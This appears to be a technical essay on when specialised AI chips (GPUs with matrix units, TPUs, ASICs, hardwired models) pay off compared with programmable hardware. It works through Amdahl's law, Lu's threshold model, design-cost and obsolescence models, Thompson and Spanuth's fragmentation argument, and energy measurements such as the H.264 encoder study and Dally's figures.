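# Trade-offs between hardware specialisation and software programmability in AI compute

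## Functions in hardware and functions in software

Specialisation means designing a chip, or part of one, to do a narrow set of tasks efficiently. Programmability is how far new software can change the behaviour of a finished chip. Increasing one usually reduces the other. A fixed-function circuit performs a single task quickly and with little energy, but that task cannot be changed after manufacture. A general processor runs whatever program its owner loads, but this flexibility takes extra time, energy and chip area.

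The trade-off matters a good deal in AI because so much of the work consists of one kind of arithmetic. A trained model is a large collection of learned numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly against examples, and inference runs the finished model, for instance each time a chatbot answers a question. Both consist mostly of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. *All About Rooflines*, part of *How To Scale Your Model*, an online guide to running large models, describes a deep-learning model as "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications". The sequence of multiplications and additions in a matrix product stays the same whatever numbers go in, so it is a natural candidate for a dedicated circuit.

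### One multiplication on two kinds of hardware

A program that multiplies 6 by 7 on a general processor, or CPU (central processing unit), is stored in memory as a list of instructions. To run it, the processor goes through roughly the following steps, condensed from a longer list in *Hardware Specialization* (2025), a Stanford CS149 lecture on parallel computing.

1. Fetch the instruction. The processor keeps the address of the next instruction in a small store and reads what is at that address.
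2. Decode it. Circuits turn the instruction's pattern of bits into control signals: multiply, take the inputs from here, put the result there.
3. Check that it can run. Earlier instructions may not have produced the 6 and the 7 yet, or the multiplier may be busy.
4. Fetch the data. The two numbers travel to the multiplier from registers, which are small, fast stores close by. If they are still in main memory, an earlier instruction has to bring them in, which takes far longer.
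5. Compute. The multiplier produces 42.
6. Store the result in a register, where later instructions can find it.

Only the fifth step does any arithmetic. A fixed-function circuit keeps that step and drops most of the rest. Wires carry 6 and 7 into a multiplier, and other wires carry 42 straight to whichever circuit needs it next. The circuit has no instructions to fetch or decode because its wiring determines the operation. The CPU's extra steps let a programmer switch from multiplying the two numbers to adding them by changing one instruction, whereas making the same change to the fixed circuit requires a new chip.

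Engineers express the efficiency lost to this freedom as a ratio of the work done by specialised hardware to the work done by programmable hardware with the same energy, chip area or money. The ratio for energy can differ widely from the ratio for money, so a figure means little unless the reader knows which resource it refers to. The Stanford lecture's rule of thumb is that fixed-function chips are 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than CPUs, but only for tasks that are limited by arithmetic and don't use floating-point numbers, the format used in most AI training.

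### From the CPU to the hardwired model

Between the CPU and the single-purpose circuit lie designs that get more arithmetic out of each instruction, or do without instructions altogether.

A GPU (graphics processing unit), now the most common chip for AI, has thousands of arithmetic units. One instruction directs many of them at once, so many multiplications share a single fetch and decode. The GPU still has to read inputs from registers or shared memory for every calculation and write the results back, according to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*. Programmers use the GPU by writing kernels, small programs that each perform one operation and need tuning to the particular chip.

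Nvidia has added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to its GPUs. These circuits multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. On Nvidia's A100 chip, one instruction multiplies an 8-by-4 block by a 4-by-8 block, which amounts to 256 multiplications. On the later H100, according to the Stanford lecture, the matrix units can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the ordinary units 134 trillion. Most of the arithmetic power of a modern "general-purpose" GPU therefore comes from specialised circuits, although software still controls which data they process.

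AI accelerators such as Google's TPU (Tensor Processing Unit) are built around a matrix unit. In the TPU, this unit is a systolic array, a grid of up to 256 by 256 small circuits, each wired to its neighbours. The chip loads weights into the grid and then streams data through it. Each circuit multiplies the number passing through by its own weight, adds the product to the running sum from the neighbour on one side, and passes the new sum to the neighbour on the other. The circuits do not access memory during the matrix multiplication. A vector unit handles other operations, and a scalar unit handles control flow and memory addresses. The TPU is therefore programmable, but according to Google Cloud it cannot run a word processor or execute bank transactions.

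An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. Its basic element is the lookup table. A table with six inputs stores 64 entries, one for each combination of ones and zeros, and engineers set these entries to choose which logical function the table performs. Thousands of tables, connected by switchable wiring, can imitate almost any digital circuit. The tables and switches take up space and slow the signals down, so the same circuit is smaller and faster when built directly in silicon.

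That last option is the ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip designed for one application or family of applications. Google uses the term for the TPU, which is programmable within its domain, whereas the Stanford lecture uses it for chips at the far end of the range, which it labels "not programmable". A hardwired model goes further still. It is an AI model whose weights are part of the chip's physical structure, so nobody can replace them by loading new ones.

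| Hardware | What can still change after manufacture | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CPU | The program, without practical limit | Anyone who can write or install software |
| GPU | The program, though only highly parallel ones run well | Programmers, through kernels and ready-made libraries |
| GPU with matrix units | The same, but not the block sizes and number formats of the matrix units | Programmers; for the matrix units, only the maker, in its next chip |
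| AI accelerator | The model, its weights and the order of operations | Users, through frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX, within what the maker's compiler supports |
| FPGA | The circuit itself, up to the chip's capacity | Engineers who can write hardware description languages |
| Fixed-function ASIC | At most, settings that the designers provided | The user, for those settings; otherwise nobody |
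| Hardwired model | Settings and small additions, but not the built-in weights | The user, for the additions; for the weights, only the maker, with a new chip |

The order follows ease of programming. If it followed how much can be changed, the FPGA would be next to the CPU, since engineers can configure it as nearly anything, including a processor. The limits on the matrix units also matter in practice. Nvidia added an 8-bit floating-point format with the H100 and a 4-bit one with the B100, and no software update can make an older chip run those formats as fast.

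According to *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025), when a model contains an operation that an ASIC does not support, the host computer's processor may have to take it over, and the extra data handling reduces the energy savings the ASIC was built to provide.

### Why moving data often limits speed

Faster arithmetic helps only if memory can supply data quickly enough. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second, has lagged behind arithmetic speed. Ma and Patterson (2026) calculate in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold.

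How much this matters depends on the task. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, much as in training, so the chip can use each weight many times after loading it. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token.

A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights occupies 140 gigabytes. A chip that reads 10 terabytes a second and performs 1,000 trillion operations a second, round numbers in the range of recent GPUs, takes 14 milliseconds to read all the weights once. The arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition per weight, takes 0.14 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle about 99 percent of the time, and a circuit that multiplied ten times faster would hardly reduce the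 time per token.

The standard way to reason about this is the roofline model, which Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, use to compare whole classes of chip. It puts a ceiling on speed:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B its memory bandwidth, and I the number of operations the task performs for each byte it reads. The chip in the example needs at least P/B = 100 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, but writing an answer for one user performs about one operation per byte. Serving many users together raises I because the chip can read the weights once for all of them, but it must still re-read each user's stored intermediate results for every token.

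Large matrix products are well suited to specialised hardware. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices takes about 2N³ operations on only 2N² input numbers, so the number of operations per byte grows with N. *How to Scale Your Model* gives this as one reason early TPUs had far better performance per dollar than the GPUs of their time.

Training and inference also differ in what they allow a designer to fix in hardware. Training constantly changes the weights, so they need memory that tolerates frequent rewriting. The weights don't change during inference, so Ma and Patterson propose keeping them in stacked flash memory, which holds about ten times as much as today's fast memory but wears out if it is rewritten too often. A hardwired model goes further and builds the weights permanently into the chip.

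### Design cost and cost per unit

Before the first chip of a new design can be made, the developer must pay a one-off cost, often called the non-recurring engineering cost. It covers the design work and the photomasks, the stencils that print a circuit's pattern onto silicon. According to the Stanford lecture, designing, verifying and creating an ASIC costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. If F is the one-off cost, n the number of chips made and c the cost of manufacturing one more, then each chip costs F/n + c. If F is $100 million, the design cost per chip is $10,000 in a run of 10,000 chips and $100 in a run of a million.

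A GPU maker spreads the design cost over buyers with different uses. An FPGA customer pays for no photomasks but pays more for each chip. The maker of a narrow ASIC has to recover its whole upfront cost from one use before that use disappears. Timing adds to the risk because, according to *How to Scale Your Model*, chip designers often bet on what algorithms will look like two or three years ahead, when the first chips arrive.

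### An operation, a model family or a single model

How dangerous that bet is depends on what exactly the designers have fixed, and the phrase "specialised AI chip" hides large differences.

Lu (2026) stresses in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* that Google designed the TPU to specialise in dense matrix arithmetic in general, rather than in any particular model. Google put the first TPU into service in 2015, two years before researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Later TPUs use the same kind of grid of arithmetic units and run transformers well. Such a chip loses its advantage only if AI moves away from large matrix products.

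A chip can also specialise in a model family. In June 2024 the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip for transformers only. Its owner could load the weights of different transformers, but the company said Sohu could not run convolutional or recurrent networks, two older families used for images and sequences. In August 2026 the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported in *AI芯片初创公司Etched估值达210亿美元 量化交易巨头Jane Street成首个客户* (2026) that Etched's systems could also run models outside the transformer family. Both descriptions rest on the company's own statements, but they suggest that even a firm founded to build chips for transformers saw some value in supporting other models.

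The narrowest option is to build a chip for a single model. The HC1 chip from the start-up Taalas runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, according to heise's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The chip still allows small sets of added weights that adjust the model's behaviour, and changes to how much text the model takes in at once. Such a chip goes out of date when a better model appears, even if that model is a transformer of the same size.

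### A matter of degree

Programmability in these chips is a matter of degree, and Lu argues that the meaning of the word changes with the dominant workload. Even the CPU, the usual standard of generality, has caches and prediction circuits tuned to how common programs behave. Graphics processors were considered special-purpose until graphics and parallel computing entered the mainstream, when they came to be considered programmable. In the age of the CPU, Lu writes, programmability meant that new software could give a machine new functions. One AI model already serves many functions, so what matters now is whether better models can run on the hardware people already own.

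Lu's account explains why engineers can call a TPU programmable. But it also implies that a chip becomes more "general" merely because its speciality grows popular, and would lose that status if the speciality fell out of use. The plainer definition of programmability, how far new software can change a finished chip's behaviour, avoids this problem. Lu's distinction between performing many functions and running better models is still useful for the hardwired HC1, which can translate a letter and then write a computer program, but can never run a new base model.

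Fixing a chip's functions in hardware also moves most of the decision about what it will run from the buyer to the designer. This raises the questions of when it is worth fixing a function in hardware, and how that choice affects where AI capability is located and who can control it. The evidence includes formal models, controlled measurements, the histories of graphics and networking, studies of AI research practice, chips in service, prototype chips with one model built in, data on who holds computing power, and the record of export rules and proposed on-chip controls.

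## Models of when a specialised chip pays

Amdahl's law gives the simplest limit on how much a specialised circuit can speed up a job. Suppose a job takes ten hours and the circuit can speed up five of them. Even if the circuit did its part instantly, the other five hours would remain, so the job could run at most twice as fast.

Hill and Marty, in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, give its modern form. If a circuit speeds up a fraction f of a computation by a factor k, then

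overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

As the circuit's speed-up k grows without limit, the speed-up of the whole job approaches 1/(1 − f), where f is the share of the original running time spent on the part the circuit takes over. With f = 0.5, a circuit that does its part 10 times faster makes the job 1.82 times faster, and one that does it 100 times faster makes the job only 1.98 times faster.

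Amdahl's law goes back to a short paper that contains no equations. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in production runs managed data, and that this work apparently had to run in sequence. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Throughput could therefore rise at most five to seven times, however fast the rest of the machine became.

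*Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) applies the law to chips that compute through the physical behaviour of their circuits. Its example is the Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, which needs both matrix inversions and multiplications. If the special chip handles only the inversions, the share of the original running time they took limits the gain. Programmers can sometimes change f by redesigning an algorithm so that more of its work runs on the fast circuit.

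### Dividing a fixed amount of hardware

Amdahl's law leaves out the chip space that a specialised circuit occupies, which could have held more programmable units. Lu's model, published in March 2026, includes this trade-off.

Lu divides the work into two shares. A share S keeps gaining from more computing because the result itself improves, as when a larger model gives better answers. The remaining share, 1 − S, is bounded. For example, when a program draws the visible surfaces of a scene at a fixed screen resolution, extra computing finishes the picture sooner but adds little to it. Bounded work can be highly parallel, so S differs from the parallel fraction in older versions of Amdahl's law.

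Let a fully programmable chip finish the whole job in one unit of time. The designer now gives a share x of the hardware to specialised logic, which does R times as much bounded work as the same amount of programmable hardware. Here R is the efficiency ratio. The programmable part handles bounded work at speed 1 − x and the specialised part at speed Rx, which add up to 1 + (R − 1)x. The growing work can use only the programmable part, at speed 1 − x. Adding the times for the two kinds of work gives

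T(x) = (1 − S)/(1 + (R − 1)x) + S/(1 − x)

To find out when specialised logic is worth having, consider moving a first tiny slice of hardware, ε, to the specialised side. The time spent on bounded work falls by about (1 − S)(R − 1)ε, and the time spent on growing work rises by about Sε. The move helps only if (1 − S)(R − 1) is greater than S, which is the same as

S < 1 − 1/R

Each further slice saves less time and costs more than the one before, because T is a convex function of x. If the first slice doesn't pay, no later one can, so the best x is zero once S reaches 1 − 1/R. With R = 10 this happens at S = 0.9, and with R = 20 at S = 0.95. Below the threshold, setting the slope of T to zero gives the best share:

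x = (q − 1)/(q + R − 1), where q = √((1 − S)(R − 1)/S)

If R = 10 and S = 0.5, then q = 3 and x = 2/12, so the designer should give one sixth of the hardware to specialised logic. The bounded work then takes 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and the growing work takes 0.5/(5/6) = 0.6. The total is 0.8, a speed-up of 1.25. Raising R to 100 lowers the best share for specialised logic to about 8 percent and raises the speed-up only to about 1.67. The speed-up stays below 2, the limit set by Amdahl's law, however large R becomes.

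| Share of growing work, S | Best x at R = 10 | Speed-up at R = 10 | Best x at R = 100 | Speed-up at R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33% | 2.00 | 16% | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 1.25 | 8% | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 5% | 1.02 | 4% | 1.14 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 1.00 | 2% | 1.05 |

The gain becomes very small well before the threshold. At R = 10 and S = 0.8, a little specialised logic still helps according to the formula, but the resulting chip is only 2 percent faster than a fully programmable one, a gain that would rarely justify the design work.

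Lu's values of S are illustrative, and the right value depends on what an organisation needs its models to do. For a laboratory trying to build better models, most of the work may belong to S. A company that needs a model just good enough to sort its incoming mail has mostly bounded work, so by the same formula it would do best to specialise heavily.

### Whether matrix units break the model

Lu's threshold depends on the assumption that the work that grows can run only on programmable hardware. Matrix units look like a counterexample, because the work added by larger models and longer answers is mostly the matrix multiplication that these units speed up.

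With S = 0.9 and R = 10, the formula's optimum has no specialised logic. But if matrix multiplication accounts for 0.7 of that 0.9, and a matrix unit does it ten times as efficiently, only 0.2 of the job still needs programmable hardware. Replacing S with 0.2 gives a chip with a third of its hardware in matrix units, which runs twice as fast as a chip without them.

Lu replies that matrix units count as programmable because dense matrix arithmetic, as in the TPU, is a "broad computational substrate". This keeps the threshold but makes it hard to test. If a specialised circuit counts as programmable whenever growing work can use it, then growing work runs on programmable hardware by definition.

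I think a more modest rule survives, though. 

A circuit that serves only one stage of one method is a poor use of chip area. The area is better used for operations that remain in use as models change, as matrix products have so far. A matrix unit is specialised in the ordinary sense of the word, but it is worthwhile because the workloads that are growing can use it.

R also depends on which programmable chip the designer uses for comparison. *Pushing the Limits of Accelerator Efficiency* describes LSSD, a programmable design with many small cores, with internal circuits that software can reconfigure. It matched the speed of four single-domain accelerators, which ran 10 to 150 times faster than a conventional CPU core, and needed at most four times the area and power of a single accelerator. So R is at most about 4 when measured against LSSD, and Lu's threshold drops to S = 0.75.

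Limited memory bandwidth further weakens the case for specialised logic. In *Single-chip heterogeneous computing*, Chung, Milder and colleagues (2010) studied chips that combine ordinary processors with custom logic, FPGAs or GPU-style cores, and warned that scarce bandwidth could shrink the benefit. Lu models this by letting R fall as x grows. This lowers the best x but leaves the threshold unchanged, because a very small slice of specialised logic never runs short of data. The threshold result holds only under this model. When a chip serves a single user and is nearly always waiting for memory, even the first slice would gain almost nothing.

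*The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) presents a model more favourable to specialisation. Hardware whose specialised parts matched the structure of the workload came close to ideal performance, while uniform hardware fell well short. But designers can achieve such a match only if they know the workload in advance, and Lu argues against narrow circuits because AI workloads keep changing.

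### Design cost and the life of a function

A chip can be faster and still lose money. In the simplest money model, a company should specialise if

A × L > F

where A is the yearly saving, L the number of years the function stays in use, and F the one-off design cost. Take round numbers for illustration: a design costs $50 million and saves $40 million a year. The function must then last 50/40 = 1.25 years, or 15 months, after the chips enter service.

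If specialised hardware does the same work at 1/R of the cost, a company that spends C a year on the function saves C(1 − 1/R) a year. A company that spends $80 million a year would save $40 million if R is 2, $72 million if R is 10 and about $79 million if R is 100. Once R reaches 10, the saving depends far more on how much the company already spends than on further increases in R. This gives an advantage to companies with very large and steady workloads, whatever the quality of their engineers.

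Design takes time as well as money. Google needed 15 months to develop its first TPU, according to Thompson and Spanuth (2018) in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. If the illustrative chip took as long to develop, its function would need to stay useful for 30 months from the start of development.

Nobody knows in advance how long an AI method will last. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year research agenda, write that AI changes over months and hardware over years, and that engineers build hardware for models that quickly become obsolete. To include the risk, let p be the chance in any year that the function goes out of use, D the design time in years, and N the longest the chip could serve. The expected saving is then

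A × (1 − p)^D × (1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(N−1))

The factor (1 − p)^D is the chance that the function is still in use when the first chips arrive. The sum in brackets is the expected number of years of service after that, where a year counts in full if the function is still in use when the year begins. With A = $40 million and N = 4, the expected savings are as follows, in millions of dollars.

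| Yearly chance of obsolescence | No design time | One year of design | Two years of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 20% | 118 | 94 | 76 |
| 30% | 101 | 71 | just under 50 |
| 50% | 75 | 38 | 19 |

If the function a chip performs has a 30 percent chance of disappearing each year, a $50 million chip that existed today would be expected to save twice its cost. The same chip would not break even if it took two years to design, and interest would reduce the value of the later savings further. But a company could avoid part of the cost by abandoning the design halfway if the function disappeared.

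Lowering the one-off cost, F, also helps. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues argue that whether a data centre can have its own chips for an application depends on managing one-off costs, and they predict in the subtitle that "accelerators will use old silicon". Thompson and Spanuth put the one-off cost in 2018 at about $80 million with leading-edge manufacturing and $30 million with an older process. A specialised chip can often use the older process because its design already gives it an advantage over general-purpose chips. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) estimates that masks for a chip with a language model built in would cost only $2 million to $3 million on an older process, but masks are just one part of F. The cost model in *Mozart* (2025) also includes verification, licences for other firms' designs, and the work of adapting software to the new chip.

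### Thompson and Spanuth's fragmentation argument

A company that specialises may leave those that don't worse off. Thompson and Spanuth, who published a shorter version of their paper in 2021, start from the economics of the CPU, which they call the universal processor. For decades, CPU sales paid for better CPUs, which attracted more buyers and so paid for further improvements. A firm that built its own chip gained a one-time speed advantage, which soon disappeared as CPUs improved.

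Thompson and Spanuth compare processors with electric motors. Early in the twentieth century, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor that could drive several appliances. Motors didn't improve fast enough for one cheap design to suit every task, so manufacturers built a different motor into each appliance. Thompson and Spanuth think processors are now going the same way because CPUs are improving more slowly. By the US government figures they use, CPU performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and by 8 percent a year from 2008 to 2013. A specialised chip's tenfold lead over CPUs would last about six years at the first rate and about thirty at the second.

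Their model compares one specialised chip with a series of steadily improving CPUs that costs the same in total. The specialised chip is the better buy if

Ps/Pu ≥ (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

Ps/Pu is its initial speed advantage. The right-hand side is the average speed of the CPUs over T years, relative to the first one, when their speed grows by λ a year and r = ln(1 + λ). T is how long the buyer has to use the specialised chip before the series of CPUs has cost as much:

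T = (m/2) × (1 + F/(κn))

Here m is the time between CPU replacements (4 years), κ the cost of making one chip of either kind ($50), F the one-off cost ($30 million) and n the number of specialised chips. The table gives Thompson and Spanuth's thresholds for n and the value of T that their formula gives for each.

| Speed advantage | Chips needed, CPUs improving 48% a year | Implied years of use | Chips needed, CPUs improving 8% a year | Implied years of use |
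|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 16 | 15,000 | 82 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 9 | 27,000 | 46 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 3 | 81,000 | 17 |

The main result is that a specialised chip twice as fast as a CPU needs 81,000 units to pay off when CPUs improve slowly, compared with a million when they improve quickly.

The low thresholds depend on unrealistically long use, which is a serious weakness. A run of 15,000 chips breaks even only if buyers keep each one for 82 years, far longer than any AI function or chip lasts. If buyers replace hardware after six years, the formula gives a break-even run of about 300,000 chips. The result is right that slower CPUs make specialised chips more attractive, but the low thresholds are not a guide to investment.

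Thompson and Spanuth compare one specialised chip with one CPU, but a data centre can run many CPUs side by side. On their figures, a CPU costs about $100, including its share of fixed costs. A chip that replaced a hundred CPUs would therefore be worth up to $10,000, and about 3,000 such chips would recover $30 million. This assumes the work can be divided neatly among a hundred CPUs, as much AI work can.

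The thresholds also depend on how one measures CPU progress. The paper cites a standard speed test on which CPUs still improved by 22 percent a year after 2005. Using that figure instead of 8 percent raises the threshold for a tenfold speed advantage from 27,000 chips to about 74,000. Rewriting software raises it further. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 a line, moving a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, and moving Microsoft Office would add about $500 million. The cost of rewriting also discourages users from moving back later.

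In the model, individual buyers' choices create a cycle. Slower progress in CPUs drives some users to specialised chips, so CPU makers lose sales and have less money for research and factories, which slows progress further. Fixed costs have also climbed. A leading-edge factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, and the number of companies with one fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to 4 in 2014–2016.

Some users cannot move from general-purpose processors to specialised chips. Databases are in heavy demand, but their transactions arrive unpredictably and are risky to process in parallel, because two withdrawals of $100 from an account holding $125 must not both succeed. Climate modellers could use specialised chips but are too few to pay for them. If users' calculations change often, each design goes out of date before it has earned back its cost. Other users have enough combined demand but cannot organise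 to pool it.

Thompson and Spanuth separate these users from two groups that do specialise. The first group, deep-learning companies and Bitcoin miners, would probably have built or bought specialised chips even if CPUs had kept improving, and they benefit. The second group switches only because CPU progress has slowed, and is worse off than if the old rate of progress had continued. The short-run net effect on society is unclear. In the long run, they fear that software tied to many different chips will delay any successor to today's silicon, because each group of users would have to rewrite its programs to adopt it.

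Specialisation clearly followed the slowdown in CPU progress, but the second half of the cycle, in which lost sales slow CPUs further, is much harder to show. Thompson and Spanuth themselves name the physical limits of miniaturisation as perhaps the most important outside cause of the change, and CPU progress slowed sharply around 2005, years before deep learning created a large market for other chips.

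Thompson and Spanuth's terminology also makes computing look more divided than it is. They count GPUs as specialised, but a GPU runs programs from physics, finance and medicine as well as AI, so many users who left the CPU now share another platform. The argument that specialised chips draw money away from general ones depends on where the specialised chips are made. Thompson and Spanuth expected many of them to be made in older factories. When an AI chip is made in a leading-edge factory, its buyers help to pay for manufacturing advances that CPU makers can also use.

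The paper acknowledges that cloud computing reduces the effect on small users. Google rents out TPUs and Amazon rents out GPUs, so a customer can use such chips without paying to design one. The customer's choice is still limited to what the large companies have decided to build.

### Costs and benefits outside the formulas

Thompson and Spanuth assume that sellers add the same markup to specialised and general-purpose chips. If a GPU maker charges far more than its costs, a large customer can save money with its own chip, even if that chip is no more efficient than the GPU, because it avoids the GPU maker's margin. A comparison of energy use would not reveal this reason to specialise.

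The formulas also omit the value of reuse and resale. A company that no longer needs a function can use its GPUs for other work or sell them, whereas a fixed-function chip for the same task is worth little more than scrap. A fuller break-even test would subtract the GPUs' expected resale value from the saving, which would weaken the case for specialisation most in the fastest-changing fields.

Finally, p depends partly on the hardware itself. Thompson and Spanuth found in interviews that even sophisticated computing companies could rarely predict what a new chip would do for them. Users more often try out existing hardware and adapt their algorithms to it, as deep-learning researchers did with GPUs. If a chip reaches enough users, the new work they design around it can prolong the life of the function it was built for. A company that can deploy a million chips therefore has some power to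 lower its own risk of obsolescence, while a start-up with a few thousand has almost none.

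## Measurements of what programmability costs

Estimating when a specialised chip is worthwhile requires a value for the efficiency ratio, which engineers can measure by running the same task on two kinds of hardware. They usually measure energy because power limits nearly every modern chip. Power is the energy per operation multiplied by operations per second, so a chip with a fixed power budget can go faster only if each operation takes less energy.

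### Turning a processor into a video encoder

*Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011; first presented in 2010) describes the step-by-step conversion of a chip with four general-purpose processors into a video encoder. The chip had to compress high-definition video into the H.264 format, which existing ASICs did well. Running ordinary software, the four processors used 500 times as much energy per frame as an ASIC, and would have needed 500 times the chip area to match its speed.

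Most of the work in H.264 encoding goes into searching for motion. The encoder divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and looks for the closest match to each block in an earlier frame. To test one position, it subtracts each pixel from its counterpart and adds up the differences, ignoring their signs. The coarse search and the finer one that follows, which is accurate to a quarter of a pixel, together took 92 percent of the energy. The last stage, which packs the results into a compact stream of bits, took less than 2 percent but has to run mostly in sequence.

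The team first added general parallel units like those in GPUs and newer Intel processors. One instruction could then process up to 18 numbers, and the processor could issue two or three operations per cycle. The chip became 14 times faster and used a tenth of the energy, but it still used 50 times as much energy as the ASIC, and about 90 percent of that energy went to overhead.

The team then built custom units for each sub-task. For the coarse search, they made an array of 256 small circuits that compares a whole block in one cycle. Special registers feed the array all the pixels at once and can shift the picture by one pixel in any of four directions, so the processor rarely has to reload data to test the next position.

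| Hardware | Energy saving over ordinary software | Energy compared with the ASIC |
|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary processors | 1 | 500 times |
| With general parallel units | about 10 times | 50 times |
| With custom units for each sub-task | about 160 times | about 3 times |

Energy use fell much less in the sequential last stage, by a factor of eight. Once the other stages used little energy, this stage accounted for most of the chip's total, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

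Each sub-task needed two or three special units, and Hameed and colleagues concede that some readers might call the result an ASIC inside a processor. They reply that developers keep their software tools and can still modify the algorithm later. That flexibility is limited, because the 256-circuit array is useful for little except comparing blocks, and new work that doesn't fit the custom units has to run on the ordinary parts of the processor, which use much more energy.

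### Why removing instruction fetch is not enough

Fetching and decoding instructions, the most obvious overhead of programmability, took less than a quarter of the original chip's energy, so removing it entirely would have made the chip less than a third more efficient. The average instruction used about 140 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly for reading data from the cache and registers, for control, and for the clock and temporary stores that keep the processor's steps in order.

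Even removing everything except the arithmetic units would have cut the processor's energy use only by a factor of 20, leaving it 25 times as high as the ASIC's. Hameed and colleagues explained in a talk on the experiment that a processor's arithmetic unit used about 5 picojoules per operation, while the 8-bit and 16-bit operations in H.264 need well under one. Narrower parallel units cut the energy of the arithmetic fourfold but that of the overhead only twofold, so overhead still used most of the energy.

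The importance of overhead therefore depends on how much energy the operation itself uses. In *The Future of Computing* (2019), Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave typical energy figures for chips made with an older, 45-nanometre process.

| Operation | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
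| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from main memory | 640 |

Floating-point operations use about ten times as much energy as the small integer operations in H.264. According to Hameed and colleagues, a machine with ten floating-point units working in parallel is therefore close to the best efficiency possible for such work. When memory reads account for most of the energy, an ASIC and a processor use similar amounts. One read from main memory uses as much energy as 173 of the 32-bit multiplications in Dally's list. The 500-fold gap therefore applies to simple integer work on data stored nearby, and not to a language model answering a single user, where the chip spends most of its time reading weights.

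Under the right conditions, the ratio can be far larger than 500. In Dally's example, a CPU took 37 cycles and 81,000 picojoules to perform one step in aligning two gene sequences. A specialised unit took one cycle and 3.1 picojoules, 26,000 times less energy, although it was made with an older manufacturing process. One unit was 37 times faster than the CPU, and about 4,000 running in parallel were 150,000 times faster. The energy saving made it practical to run that many at once.

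The complete system, Darwin, processed each stretch of DNA about 15,000 times faster than the original software. Its designers had to replace the original algorithms with ones better suited to hardware, which made the program 2.1 times slower until they built the special circuits. Part of the speedup attributed to hardware in such comparisons therefore comes from redesigning the algorithms.

### How a matrix unit spreads the overhead

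The custom video units worked because each instruction triggered hundreds of operations. Matrix units do the same for AI. Dally puts the overhead of a GPU instruction at 30 picojoules, which covers fetching the instruction, decoding it and fetching its inputs. The table gives his figures, with a last column that adds the overhead to the arithmetic energy and divides the total by the number of operations.

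| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic, picojoules | Overhead as share of total | Total per operation, picojoules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 95% | 15.8 |
| Four multiplications, summed | 8 | 6 | 83% | 4.5 |
| 16-bit matrix instruction | 128 | 130 | 19% | 1.25 |
| 8-bit matrix instruction | 1,024 | 230 | 12% | 0.25 |

The 16-bit arithmetic takes about 1 picojoule per operation in the matrix unit, compared with 0.75 for the simple instruction. Total energy per operation still falls nearly thirteenfold, but only because 128 operations share the overhead that two share in the simple instruction. The 8-bit instruction cuts energy per operation by another factor of five, mostly because 8-bit numbers take less energy to multiply.

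In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Dally gave lower arithmetic energies for the matrix instructions, and overheads of 22 and 16 percent of total energy. The same slide lists an overhead of 2,000 percent for the simple instruction, but that is a percentage of the arithmetic energy alone.

If overhead is 12 to 19 percent of the total, removing all of it would improve efficiency by less than a quarter. This is the basis for Dally's claim, reported in *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog, that GPUs can be "as efficient as dedicated accelerators" and remain fully programmable. The claim holds for the overhead in his table, but the table leaves out other overheads of a general-purpose chip, such as large caches, long wires and circuits that AI work never uses.

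Nvidia's experiments suggest that a gap remains. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (2023), Dally reported that a small experimental accelerator performed 39 trillion 8-bit operations per joule. His slides list 9 trillion for the H100 GPU, but dividing its peak speed without sparsity by its rated 700 watts gives about 3 trillion. The comparison favours the accelerator, which ran at a very low voltage, had a tiny memory and worked on data in which half the numbers were zero. Programmability accounts for only part of the difference, and the published figures don't show how much.

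Dally's table is also a calculation for a manufacturing process older than any GPU with matrix units, so it does not describe a chip in use. *Wattchmen* (Tran, Maiterth and colleagues, 2026) measured one such chip, Nvidia's V100, from outside. It ran 90 short test programs, each repeating a known mix of instructions until the power settled, then solved the resulting 90 equations to find the energy each instruction uses. The results predicted the energy use of 16 real programs with an average error of 14 percent.

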